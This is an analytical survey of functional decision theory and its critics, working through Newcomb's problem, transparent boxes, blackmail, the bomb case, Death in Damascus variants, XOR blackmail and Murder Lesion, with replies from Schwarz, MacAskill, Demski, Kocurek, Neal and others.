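An FDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem, although it had seemed that a consistent agent must either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain. The predictor's forecast depends on her decision function but the cancer does not, so she draws an arrow from the function to the forecast and none to the cancer.

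The lesion changes what the agent wants, so agents with and without it run different functions, and she must not know which function is hers. If her credence that she has the lesion is p, smoking is better by only p × $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it is contrived for an agent not to know her own desires in this way, and they advise philosophers to abandon the example. They prefer to use XOR Blackmail against EDT.

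To show that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causalist two binding contracts. One commits her to one-boxing and takes effect before the prediction. The other commits her not to smoke and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would sign the first and refuse the second, because only the first improves her prospects. A causalist can explain this difference without FDT, because signing before the prediction causes the predictor to fill the box, while taking one box afterwards does not.

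### Dominance and rewarded irrationality

Two-boxing dominates one-boxing if the contents of the box stay fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument presupposes the causalist's way of imagining alternatives, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If the agent instead holds fixed the link between her decision function and the prediction, switching to two boxes makes her poorer. Dominance cannot decide between the theories, since even conditioning on the act yields a kind of dominance, by which refraining from smoking beats smoking.

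The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, denied that causalists imagine anything impossible. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he wrote that a causalist who considers taking one box imagines that her decision function outputs "one box". The prediction may be wrong in that situation, but a fallible predictor can be wrong without contradiction. This reply does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares's point about dominance, since a causalist still needs a reason to hold the prediction fixed.

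Gibbard and Harper explained why one-boxers end up rich by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this can happen. A predictor could enrich everyone who always picks the alphabetically first option, and that would not make the rule a good way to make decisions in general. But people already know that the alphabetical rule does badly elsewhere, whereas the rationality of one-boxing is in dispute. Newcomb's predictor also pays anyone she expects to take one box, regardless of how they reach that decision.

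Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that problem. They know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they admit that they cannot define fairness precisely. In one of their examples, someone copies an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on acts, yet the FDT agent always loses and a causalist might not. They regard this as unfair to the FDT agent, so they need a stricter definition than the one they give.

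### When the million is visible

Gibbard and Harper's other reply to the one-boxer was a case in which the agent sees what is in the box before choosing. Evidentialists and causalists both take the extra thousand in this case, but an FDT agent leaves it.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the thousand on seeing two full boxes. An FDT agent who sees a full box does not hold its contents fixed when she compares her options. What she sees tells her only which input her function has received, and she asks what its output for that input should be. Assuming that she would take both boxes if she saw an empty one, the values are:

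EU(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The second figure is low because the box would very probably be empty if her function's output were "both boxes". She reasons this way even though she can see that the box is full.

Yudkowsky and Soares try to make this less strange by comparing it with a case of Derek Parfit's. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. Once in the city, a selfish causalist or evidentialist has no reason to pay, so the driver leaves her to die. Many people think she should pay, yet would take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares see no relevant difference and suspect that gratitude to the driver affects people's intuitions.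 (Someone who thinks the agent owes the driver money may consider that a perfectly good difference.)

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that causalists and evidentialists would both bind themselves in advance to leave the thousand dollars, and that an evidentialist would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the million. An FDT agent needs neither the commitment nor the blindfold. Their main argument for FDT, however, is that agents who follow it end up rich.

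### Blackmail and the bomb

Schwarz thinks such advice is "insane" when the agent already knows what situation she is in. His main example is blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss. In their version, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only after predicting that the agent will pay. An agent disposed to pay loses $1,000, while one disposed to refuse loses $1,000,000 only if the blackmailer wrongly predicts that she will pay. An FDT agent therefore refuses if the chance of that mistake is below 0.1 percent, even after receiving the blackmail letter.

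Schwarz lowers the demand to $1. With the same million at stake, an FDT agent still refuses if the chance of a mistake is below one in a million. Schwarz objects that the agent can no longer avoid the blackmail. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

The philosopher William MacAskill described a case with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if he predicted that she would take Right. He left a note saying that he had predicted Right. His error rate is one in a trillion trillion.

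Under FDT, being disposed to take Left almost certainly saves the agent $100 and carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning. Unless burning is worse than losing about $10²⁶, she should therefore take Left under FDT, even though she can see the bomb. MacAskill holds that an agent who knows exactly what each act will bring should choose the one with the best result, and that any plausible decision theory must respect this principle.

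In a reply posted below the critique, the researcher Abram Demski rejected the principle. Demski said that FDT was a loose label for a family of theories and defended it through a more definite member, updateless decision theory, which evaluates a plan by the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. The bomb case specifies the predictor's error rate, so it also covers all the people who were disposed to take Left and found no bomb there. By the earlier probabilities, taking Left is the better plan, and the agent who burns has lost an extremely good bet.

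MacAskill had objected that judging by earlier probabilities would make someone order an avocado sandwich after discovering that she prefers hummus. Demski answered that the best plan by the earlier probabilities is "order whichever I turn out to like". This answers the sandwich objection but not the bomb case, where the agent can agree that taking Left was the best plan to have and still ask why she should carry it out now.

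Two proposals separate these questions. MacAskill suggests applying CDT to dispositions as well as acts, so that refusing blackmail can be the right disposition to have even though paying is the right act. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, an essay from July 2026, treats FDT as a theory of what one should have bound oneself to do. This keeps FDT's recommendations without requiring anyone to call burning to death rational. Yudkowsky and Soares want more than this, because they reserve the word "rational" for a way of deciding that recommends its own use, and CDT advises an agent who expects to meet predictors to stop following CDT.

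### Who gets the most utility?

Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better than causalists. Among people who have already received a blackmail letter, or who can already see the million, causalists do better. FDT agents do better over a lifetime if their reputation keeps blackmailers away, but a vengeful causalist gets the same protection. To build a successful agent, Schwarz would make a causalist care about others rather than change her decision theory.

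In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, the man would probably not exist, so if he follows FDT too, he has children and is miserable. One commenter replied that the father faced the same choice only if the father's own existence depended on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that the son needs only some reason to believe the choices were the same, and asked for a proper FDT calculation. That calculation requires knowing how the father's choice would vary with FDT's output.

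The statistician Arvid Sjölander complains that decision theorists often declare one theory better than another without defining what it is to do well. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes testing a theory by imposing it on a whole population and measuring the results. Under certain assumptions, the theory that does best is a new one of Sjölander's own, which tells each agent to choose the act that, according to her own model, would give her in particular the most. Yudkowsky and Soares said they lacked a general measure of this sort.

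### Supposing the impossible

A fixed function has the same output for a given input in every possible world. If an agent's function returns "one box", it could no more have returned "both boxes" for the same input than 6288 + 1048 could have had a different sum. Counterfactuals with impossible "if" clauses are called counterpossibles, and FDT seems to need them for every decision. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of counterpossibles and call this the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. Their formula works only if someone supplies a diagram of what depends on what, and they do not know how to construct one from evidence.

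Schwarz explains that the gap matters because, in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. So if FDT returned "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty, but it would also be full and contain a round square. If an agent suspends some of her logic to avoid this, her credences may no longer obey the laws of probability. She also needs to know whether changing FDT's answer to one problem would change its answers to others.

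Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may well be necessarily true. But a mathematician who does this doesn't yet know whether the conjecture is true, so she seems to be conditioning on a possibility she hasn't ruled out, which is the evidentialist's method. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that this method would undermine functional decision theory. If the predictor only checks for a gene that is common among two-boxers, learning that her function returns "one box" would make an agent think she probably lacks the gene, so she would one-box. By the same reasoning, she would give up smoking in the lesion case.

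The philosopher Alexander Kocurek, who favors CDT, gives a more promising answer in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Kocurek distinguishes two readings of "if my decision function returned 'both boxes'". On the first, "my decision function" means the particular function the agent actually uses, which makes the supposition a counterpossible. On the second, it means whichever function she uses, and the supposition is possible because she could have used a different one. Few people know exactly what function describes their decisions, so the second reading suits them better. Kocurek argues that this reading still yields one-boxing and smoking.

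This seems right when the predictor has examined the agent, since a different way of deciding would have led to a different prediction. It is less clearly right for the twins. If one twin had used a different function, the other would presumably have kept using the old one, and FDT's first example would no longer show what it was meant to show.

Kocurek allows that an artificial agent with access to its own source code might be certain which function it runs, and would then face real counterpossibles. He suggests treating an impossible supposition in such cases as a change in what the agent's words mean. The theorist can then still describe the agent's credences with ordinary logic and probability, even when the agent supposes a contradiction in its own terms. This answers Schwarz's worry about probability. But it leaves open which reinterpretations are reasonable, so an FDT agent would still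 not know what to put in its diagram.

### When two things run the same function

Even with a theory of counterpossibles, an FDT agent has to know which things in the world run her decision function. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two machines compute the same function if foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different functions if they use it as we do. MacAskill concludes that which function a machine computes depends on how people interpret its display, and so does whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm. Demski replied that the problem affects other decision theories too. But a causalist facing Newcomb's boxes can choose without solving it.

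Many predictors would not run anything like the agent's algorithm. In another of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor looks only at nationality. FDT then seems to recommend two-boxing, because nationality does not depend on the output of the agent's decision function. Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill thinks that would make the theory much less appealing, since the usual case for one-boxing did not depend on how the predictor worked. It would also mean that a tiny change could alter the right choice, because one could turn a simple physical cause into a full simulation of the agent by small steps, and at some step FDT would have to switch from two-boxing to one-boxing.

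In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues that the method of prediction should matter, but for reasons a causalist can accept. He describes predictors who could exist today and who use statistical patterns to predict well enough for EDT to favor one-boxing. He says people should take both boxes in these cases. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If a simulated person is conscious, a participant cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Her choice may then cause the predictor to fill the box, so CDT recommends one-boxing. This lets a causalist one-box where the case for it is strongest, without counterpossibles, but only if a simulation can be conscious and cares what the original receives.

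## Levinstein and Soares's "Cheating Death in Damascus" and the replies, 2017 to 2026

Philosophers who disagree about Newcomb's problem tend to disagree about the visible million and the bomb as well, so none of these cases is likely to persuade someone who starts on the other side. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, circulated in March 2017 and published in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, Levinstein and Soares instead argued from variants of Gibbard and Harper's other case, where they expected people to agree on the answer. If those cases established functional decision theory, one-boxing would follow from the theory. In the 2017 abstract they called the counterexamples to EDT and CDT "fatal", but they dropped the word from the published abstract.

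### A dollar to die in Aleppo

In the 1978 story, the man has no reason to prefer either city. In Levinstein and Soares's version, the predictor is perfect and fleeing costs $1, so he has a reason to stay, because he will die wherever he goes and would lose the dollar by fleeing.

An FDT agent gets this answer by considering what would happen if his decision function had one output or the other. Death's location varies with the output, so he never escapes:

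EU(stay) = $0

EU(flee) = −$1

The functional decision theorist stays, as an evidentialist would. A causalist who deliberates in Joyce's way ends up indifferent, with almost even credences, and may stay or go. Levinstein and Soares suppose that he decides with a mental coin whose bias matches his credences, and that Death can foresee how it lands. He then pays the fare almost half the time and dies every time. According to *New paper*, MIRI's post announcing the work, a causalist will "give up arbitrary amounts of utility" in this way. That is an exaggeration. He might pay $500, but he values his life at $1,000, so once the fare exceeds that sum he does better to stay, no matter where he thinks Death will be.

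In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an anonymous critic objects that the Death in Damascus story makes no sense for a causalist. If Death is certain to find her, either she has false beliefs about what she will do or she fails to choose the best response to her beliefs. Soares answers that this assumes the causalist's idea of a best response. An FDT agent who is sure he will stay has no better response than staying. Soares grants that any deterministic agent has to imagine acts she will not perform, but he objects that a causalist imagines the wrong impossibilities, such as escaping a perfect predictor. Schwarz points out that a fallible predictor can be wrong without contradiction. This helps the causalist if Death is merely very good at predicting, but not if Death is perfect. Levinstein and Soares say their argument works just as well with a nearly perfect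 Death.

Levinstein and Soares also say that Death need not know how the man thinks. Death may just look up the man's location in a book, and as long as the book is reliable, its entry depends on the man's decision function. But they describe a Newcomb predictor who goes only by eye color, in a world where 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. They say a blue-eyed FDT agent should take both boxes, because this prediction does not depend on her decision function. So a record of accurate predictions is not enough to show dependence, and the man in Damascus needs some view of how the book came to be right.

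Ahmed's coin is an easier case for FDT. An FDT agent values the options as an evidentialist does, so it buys the coin. Levinstein and Soares found it hard to believe that even committed causalists would actually refuse, though Joyce defends refusing. They allowed that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin, so they also devised a case meant to cover every standard version.

### Death on Olympus

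In Death on Olympus, the man can stay in Damascus, travel free to Aleppo or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death has predicted where he will be and is waiting there. If he escapes Death, he lives forever, which is worth $1,000 to him. If he dies on Olympus, he gets to talk with the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501. After subtracting the cost of the climb, dying on Olympus is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

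| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Both cities dominate Olympus, since each has a higher payoff in every column. Carl, who follows CDT, therefore goes to one of the cities, where Death is waiting, and gets 0. Fiona, who follows FDT, reasons that Death will be wherever her function sends her. She would therefore get 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus, so she climbs. An evidentialist also climbs. Levinstein and Soares conclude that every standard version of CDT gives the wrong advice here. The only version they know of that avoids this is Wolfgang Spohn's unusual one, which also recommends one-boxing.

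A committed two-boxer has already rejected much of this argument. Without Damascus, the table has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with Aleppo as two-boxing and Olympus as one-boxing. Aleppo is better wherever Death is, but people who choose it do worse. Anyone who accepts the dominance argument for two-boxing can accept it here too. Two-boxing can also be defended without relying on dominance. Some of its recent defenders think a dominated act can sometimes be rational, so they could consistently take both boxes and climb Olympus.

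Putting Damascus back does weaken one of the causalist's usual replies. Gibbard and Harper said that a two-boxer is poor because she never had a chance at the million. Carl cannot say this when he dies in Aleppo, because he could have had 1,000 by staying in Damascus. Fiona could have had 1,000 in either city, because Death was beside her on the mountain. The best option available to each of them was worth the same, and Fiona came closer to that amount than Carl did.

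Carl's calculation is also a poor guide to what he will get. Someone who has settled on two boxes in Newcomb's problem assigns that act a U-utility of $11,000, which is also what she expects to receive. Carl ends his deliberation with even credences in the two cities, and each has a U-utility of 500, although he knows he will get nothing. A causalist can reply that U is meant to measure how much good an act would do, not to forecast what the agent will get. That reply is consistent, but Carl's deliberation still never brings U and V into agreement, as a settled two-boxer's does.

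Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who exploits causalists by predicting what they will buy. In a simple version, two boxes cost $1 each and a customer may buy at most one. The seller has put $3 in every box she predicted the customer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. At least one box is always full, so a causalist must think that one of them has at least an even chance of holding $3, and she buys it. But the box a customer buys is full only a quarter of the time, so the causalist pays $1 for an average return of 75 cents. An agent who follows EDT or FDT buys neither box. The causalist could have done the same, so she cannot blame her loss on a lack of opportunity.

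Soares also rejects the complaint that such problems are unfair to CDT. He argues in the MIRI exchange that if it is unfair to fault CDT for the acts it recommends in these cases, there are no grounds for faulting any choice in any problem.

A causalist might even climb Olympus if she accepts Neal's view that near-perfect prediction requires simulating the person. Suppose Carl thinks he is as likely to be Death's simulation as the original, cares only about what the original gets, and expects the other version of himself to climb. Climbing is then worth 500. If he chooses Aleppo instead and is the simulation, he sends Death there, and the original survives on the mountain but gets −1. If he is the original, he escapes Death and gets 1,000. Choosing Aleppo is therefore worth 499.50 on average, 0.50 less than climbing. If Carl were even slightly more confident that he is the original, he would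 go to a city instead.

### Termites and red lights

EDT gives the same advice as FDT in all the cases so far, so Levinstein and Soares needed another case to show why EDT is still wrong. They took one from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A woman has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumor is true. He sends her a letter if and only if either the house is free of termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. She has just received the letter, which explains all this.

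An evidentialist pays. Given the letter, paying means that she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing means that she has them and loses $1,000,000. But paying does nothing about termites. A causalist refuses for that reason, and so does an FDT agent, because her decision function affects when she gets a letter but not the state of her house. If t is the probability of termites, the two policies are worth:

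EU(pay) = −$1,000,000 × t − $1,000 × (1 − t)

EU(refuse) = −$1,000,000 × t

These are the figures Soares uses in the MIRI exchange. In the published article, he and Levinstein charge the payer $1,000 even when the house has termites. This doesn't change the advice, but it makes refusing look $1,000 better, even though a perfect predictor would never write to a payer whose house was infested.

The case is called XOR Blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of two". Yudkowsky objects, in an entry on the *termite dilemma*, that people don't normally call this blackmail. The case has two advantages over the smoking lesion. The woman fully knows her own desires, and Eells's reply, that an agent who can feel her desire already has the bad news, does not apply.

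The critic in the MIRI exchange thought that refusing was the best policy to adopt in advance, but that someone holding the letter should pay. Soares denied that the letter changes anything, since paying would still have no effect on termites. Payers look better off if one counts only people who receive letters, because the predictor writes to payers only when their houses have no termites. If one counts everyone, payers have termites just as often as refusers and end up with less money.

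Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, also reject EDT. They agree with Lewis that evidentialists manage the news, like an ostrich with its head in the sand, but they think he chose a bad example in Newcomb's problem. The answer to that problem is disputed, and an FDT agent takes one box without managing the news, so one-boxing is not in itself a sign of the ostrich's mistake, even if FDT is flawed in other ways. According to Bentham's Bulldog, Levinstein does not accept FDT himself.

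Levinstein and Soares's own example has no supernatural predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. While he waits, they show him a light in each of two rounds. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and otherwise it is green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. One version avoids most disputes about such memory loss by making one light bright and the other dim, in random order, so that the two rounds never look the same.

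Suppose John sees a dim red light. His credence that he will be tortured is 0.9 if he does not pay and about 0.867 if he does. A person who pays sometimes sees red only because he rigged the light in the previous round, so red is weaker evidence of tails for him. An evidentialist who dreads torture enough will pay a dollar to lower that credence by about three percentage points. A causalist and an FDT agent will keep the dollar, since paying has no effect on the coin.

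The captors torture people who pay exactly as often as people who do not, so an evidentialist who pays cannot defend her choice by pointing to better results, as one-boxers do. Isaacs and Levinstein compare her to a migraine sufferer who is glad to learn that she once paid for false warnings, because this makes the warning she has just received less likely to be true. They think the termite letter supports the same charge, but that John's case is stronger because he only has to predict himself and pays directly to tamper with a signal. They concede that an evidentialist who accepted only ratifiable acts would probably not pay, which limits their conclusion to the classic form of EDT.

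### The button and the lesion

Levinstein and Soares see Egan's Psychopath Button as a less serious problem for CDT than Egan did. They think Joyce's version of CDT gets the case nearly right, since Paul ends his deliberation confident that he will not press the button, though he may keep a small chance of doing so.

An FDT agent never presses the button. On the reading Levinstein and Soares prefer, a psychopath just is someone who would do certain things in certain circumstances, and a person's decision function determines what those things are. If Paul's function output "press", he would be a psychopath and the button would kill him. Levinstein and Soares hold that whether Paul is a psychopath depends on his decision, just as a prediction would, even though it was settled at his birth and nothing he does now can cause it to have been otherwise.

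Levinstein and Soares mention another reading, on which psychopathy bypasses a person's reasoning and partly controls his behavior directly. FDT's advice can then change. If being a psychopath has no influence on the output of Paul's function, he should use his initial credence of 5 percent, which favors pressing, as does the CDT advice that Egan criticized. So what an FDT agent should do depends on what psychopathy is, which the story does not clearly specify.

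A similar question arises in Murder Lesion, the assassin case to which Ghosh applied her computer calculation. A woman is deciding whether to shoot a despot. In Joyce's version, 20 percent of the population have a brain lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of these, 80 percent shoot and always miss. Of those without the lesion, 10 percent shoot and always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0.

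A causalist who starts with a 20 percent credence that she has the lesion gives shooting a U-utility of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so shooters average −16.7. As she becomes more confident that she will shoot, she becomes more confident that she has the lesion. When her credence that she has it reaches 25 percent, shooting and not shooting have the same U-utility. Levinstein and Soares say that she will then shoot with a probability of 25 percent, however strong the correlation between the lesion and shooting. They confuse her credence that she has the lesion with her credence that she will shoot. With Joyce's figures, her credence that she will shoot is about 32 percent at that point, and the two credences match only if nearly everyone with the lesion shoots and nearly everyone without it does not. In that case, causalists average −7.5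 and people who never shoot get 0. Levinstein and Soares think this shows that the causalist is irrational.

They cannot draw the FDT agent's diagram in the same way, because a lesion cannot change the output of a fixed function and has to affect her act by some other route. In the version they work out, everyone is born with a tendency either to sometimes shoot automatically or to sometimes hold back automatically, and the lesion makes the first tendency more likely. When people don't act automatically, they do whatever FDT recommends. If y is the chance of acting automatically, recommending "shoot" adds 2 × (1 − y) to the expected payoff and recommending "don't shoot" adds nothing, so an FDT agent shoots.

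People who shoot may still do worse on average than people who don't, which Levinstein and Soares attribute to factors outside FDT's control. Two-boxers explain their poverty in much the same way. To compare the two defenses with invented figures, suppose that 90 percent of people with the lesion have the tendency to shoot, 90 percent of the rest have the tendency to hold back, and everyone acts automatically 90 percent of the time. If FDT recommends shooting, those who shoot average about −11.8 and those who don't get 0, largely because so many of the shooters would have shot whatever FDT recommended. Yet the population as a whole averages −3.94, and this would fall to −4.14 if FDT recommended holding back.

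Newcomb's problem gives a different result. If everyone who now takes both boxes became disposed to take one, the predictor would fill more boxes and the population would be richer. So FDT's defense passes a test that the causalist's fails. But a causalist will give this test little weight, because it measures the effect of changing people's dispositions before the prediction, and she is choosing after it. Sjölander directs his complaint about undefined success at Levinstein and Soares in particular, for their verdicts on Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus. His population test would supply a standard of success, but a two-boxer would first have to accept it.

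The detailed version of Murder Lesion also undermines the charge against CDT. If the lesion bypasses deliberation, a causalist who concludes that she should shoot learns nothing about whether she has the lesion. Her credence stays at 20 percent, shooting stays ahead by 2, and she shoots for the same reason as the FDT agent. The causalist is unstable only because Levinstein and Soares give her a diagram in which the lesion influences her decision, which they reject for the FDT agent.
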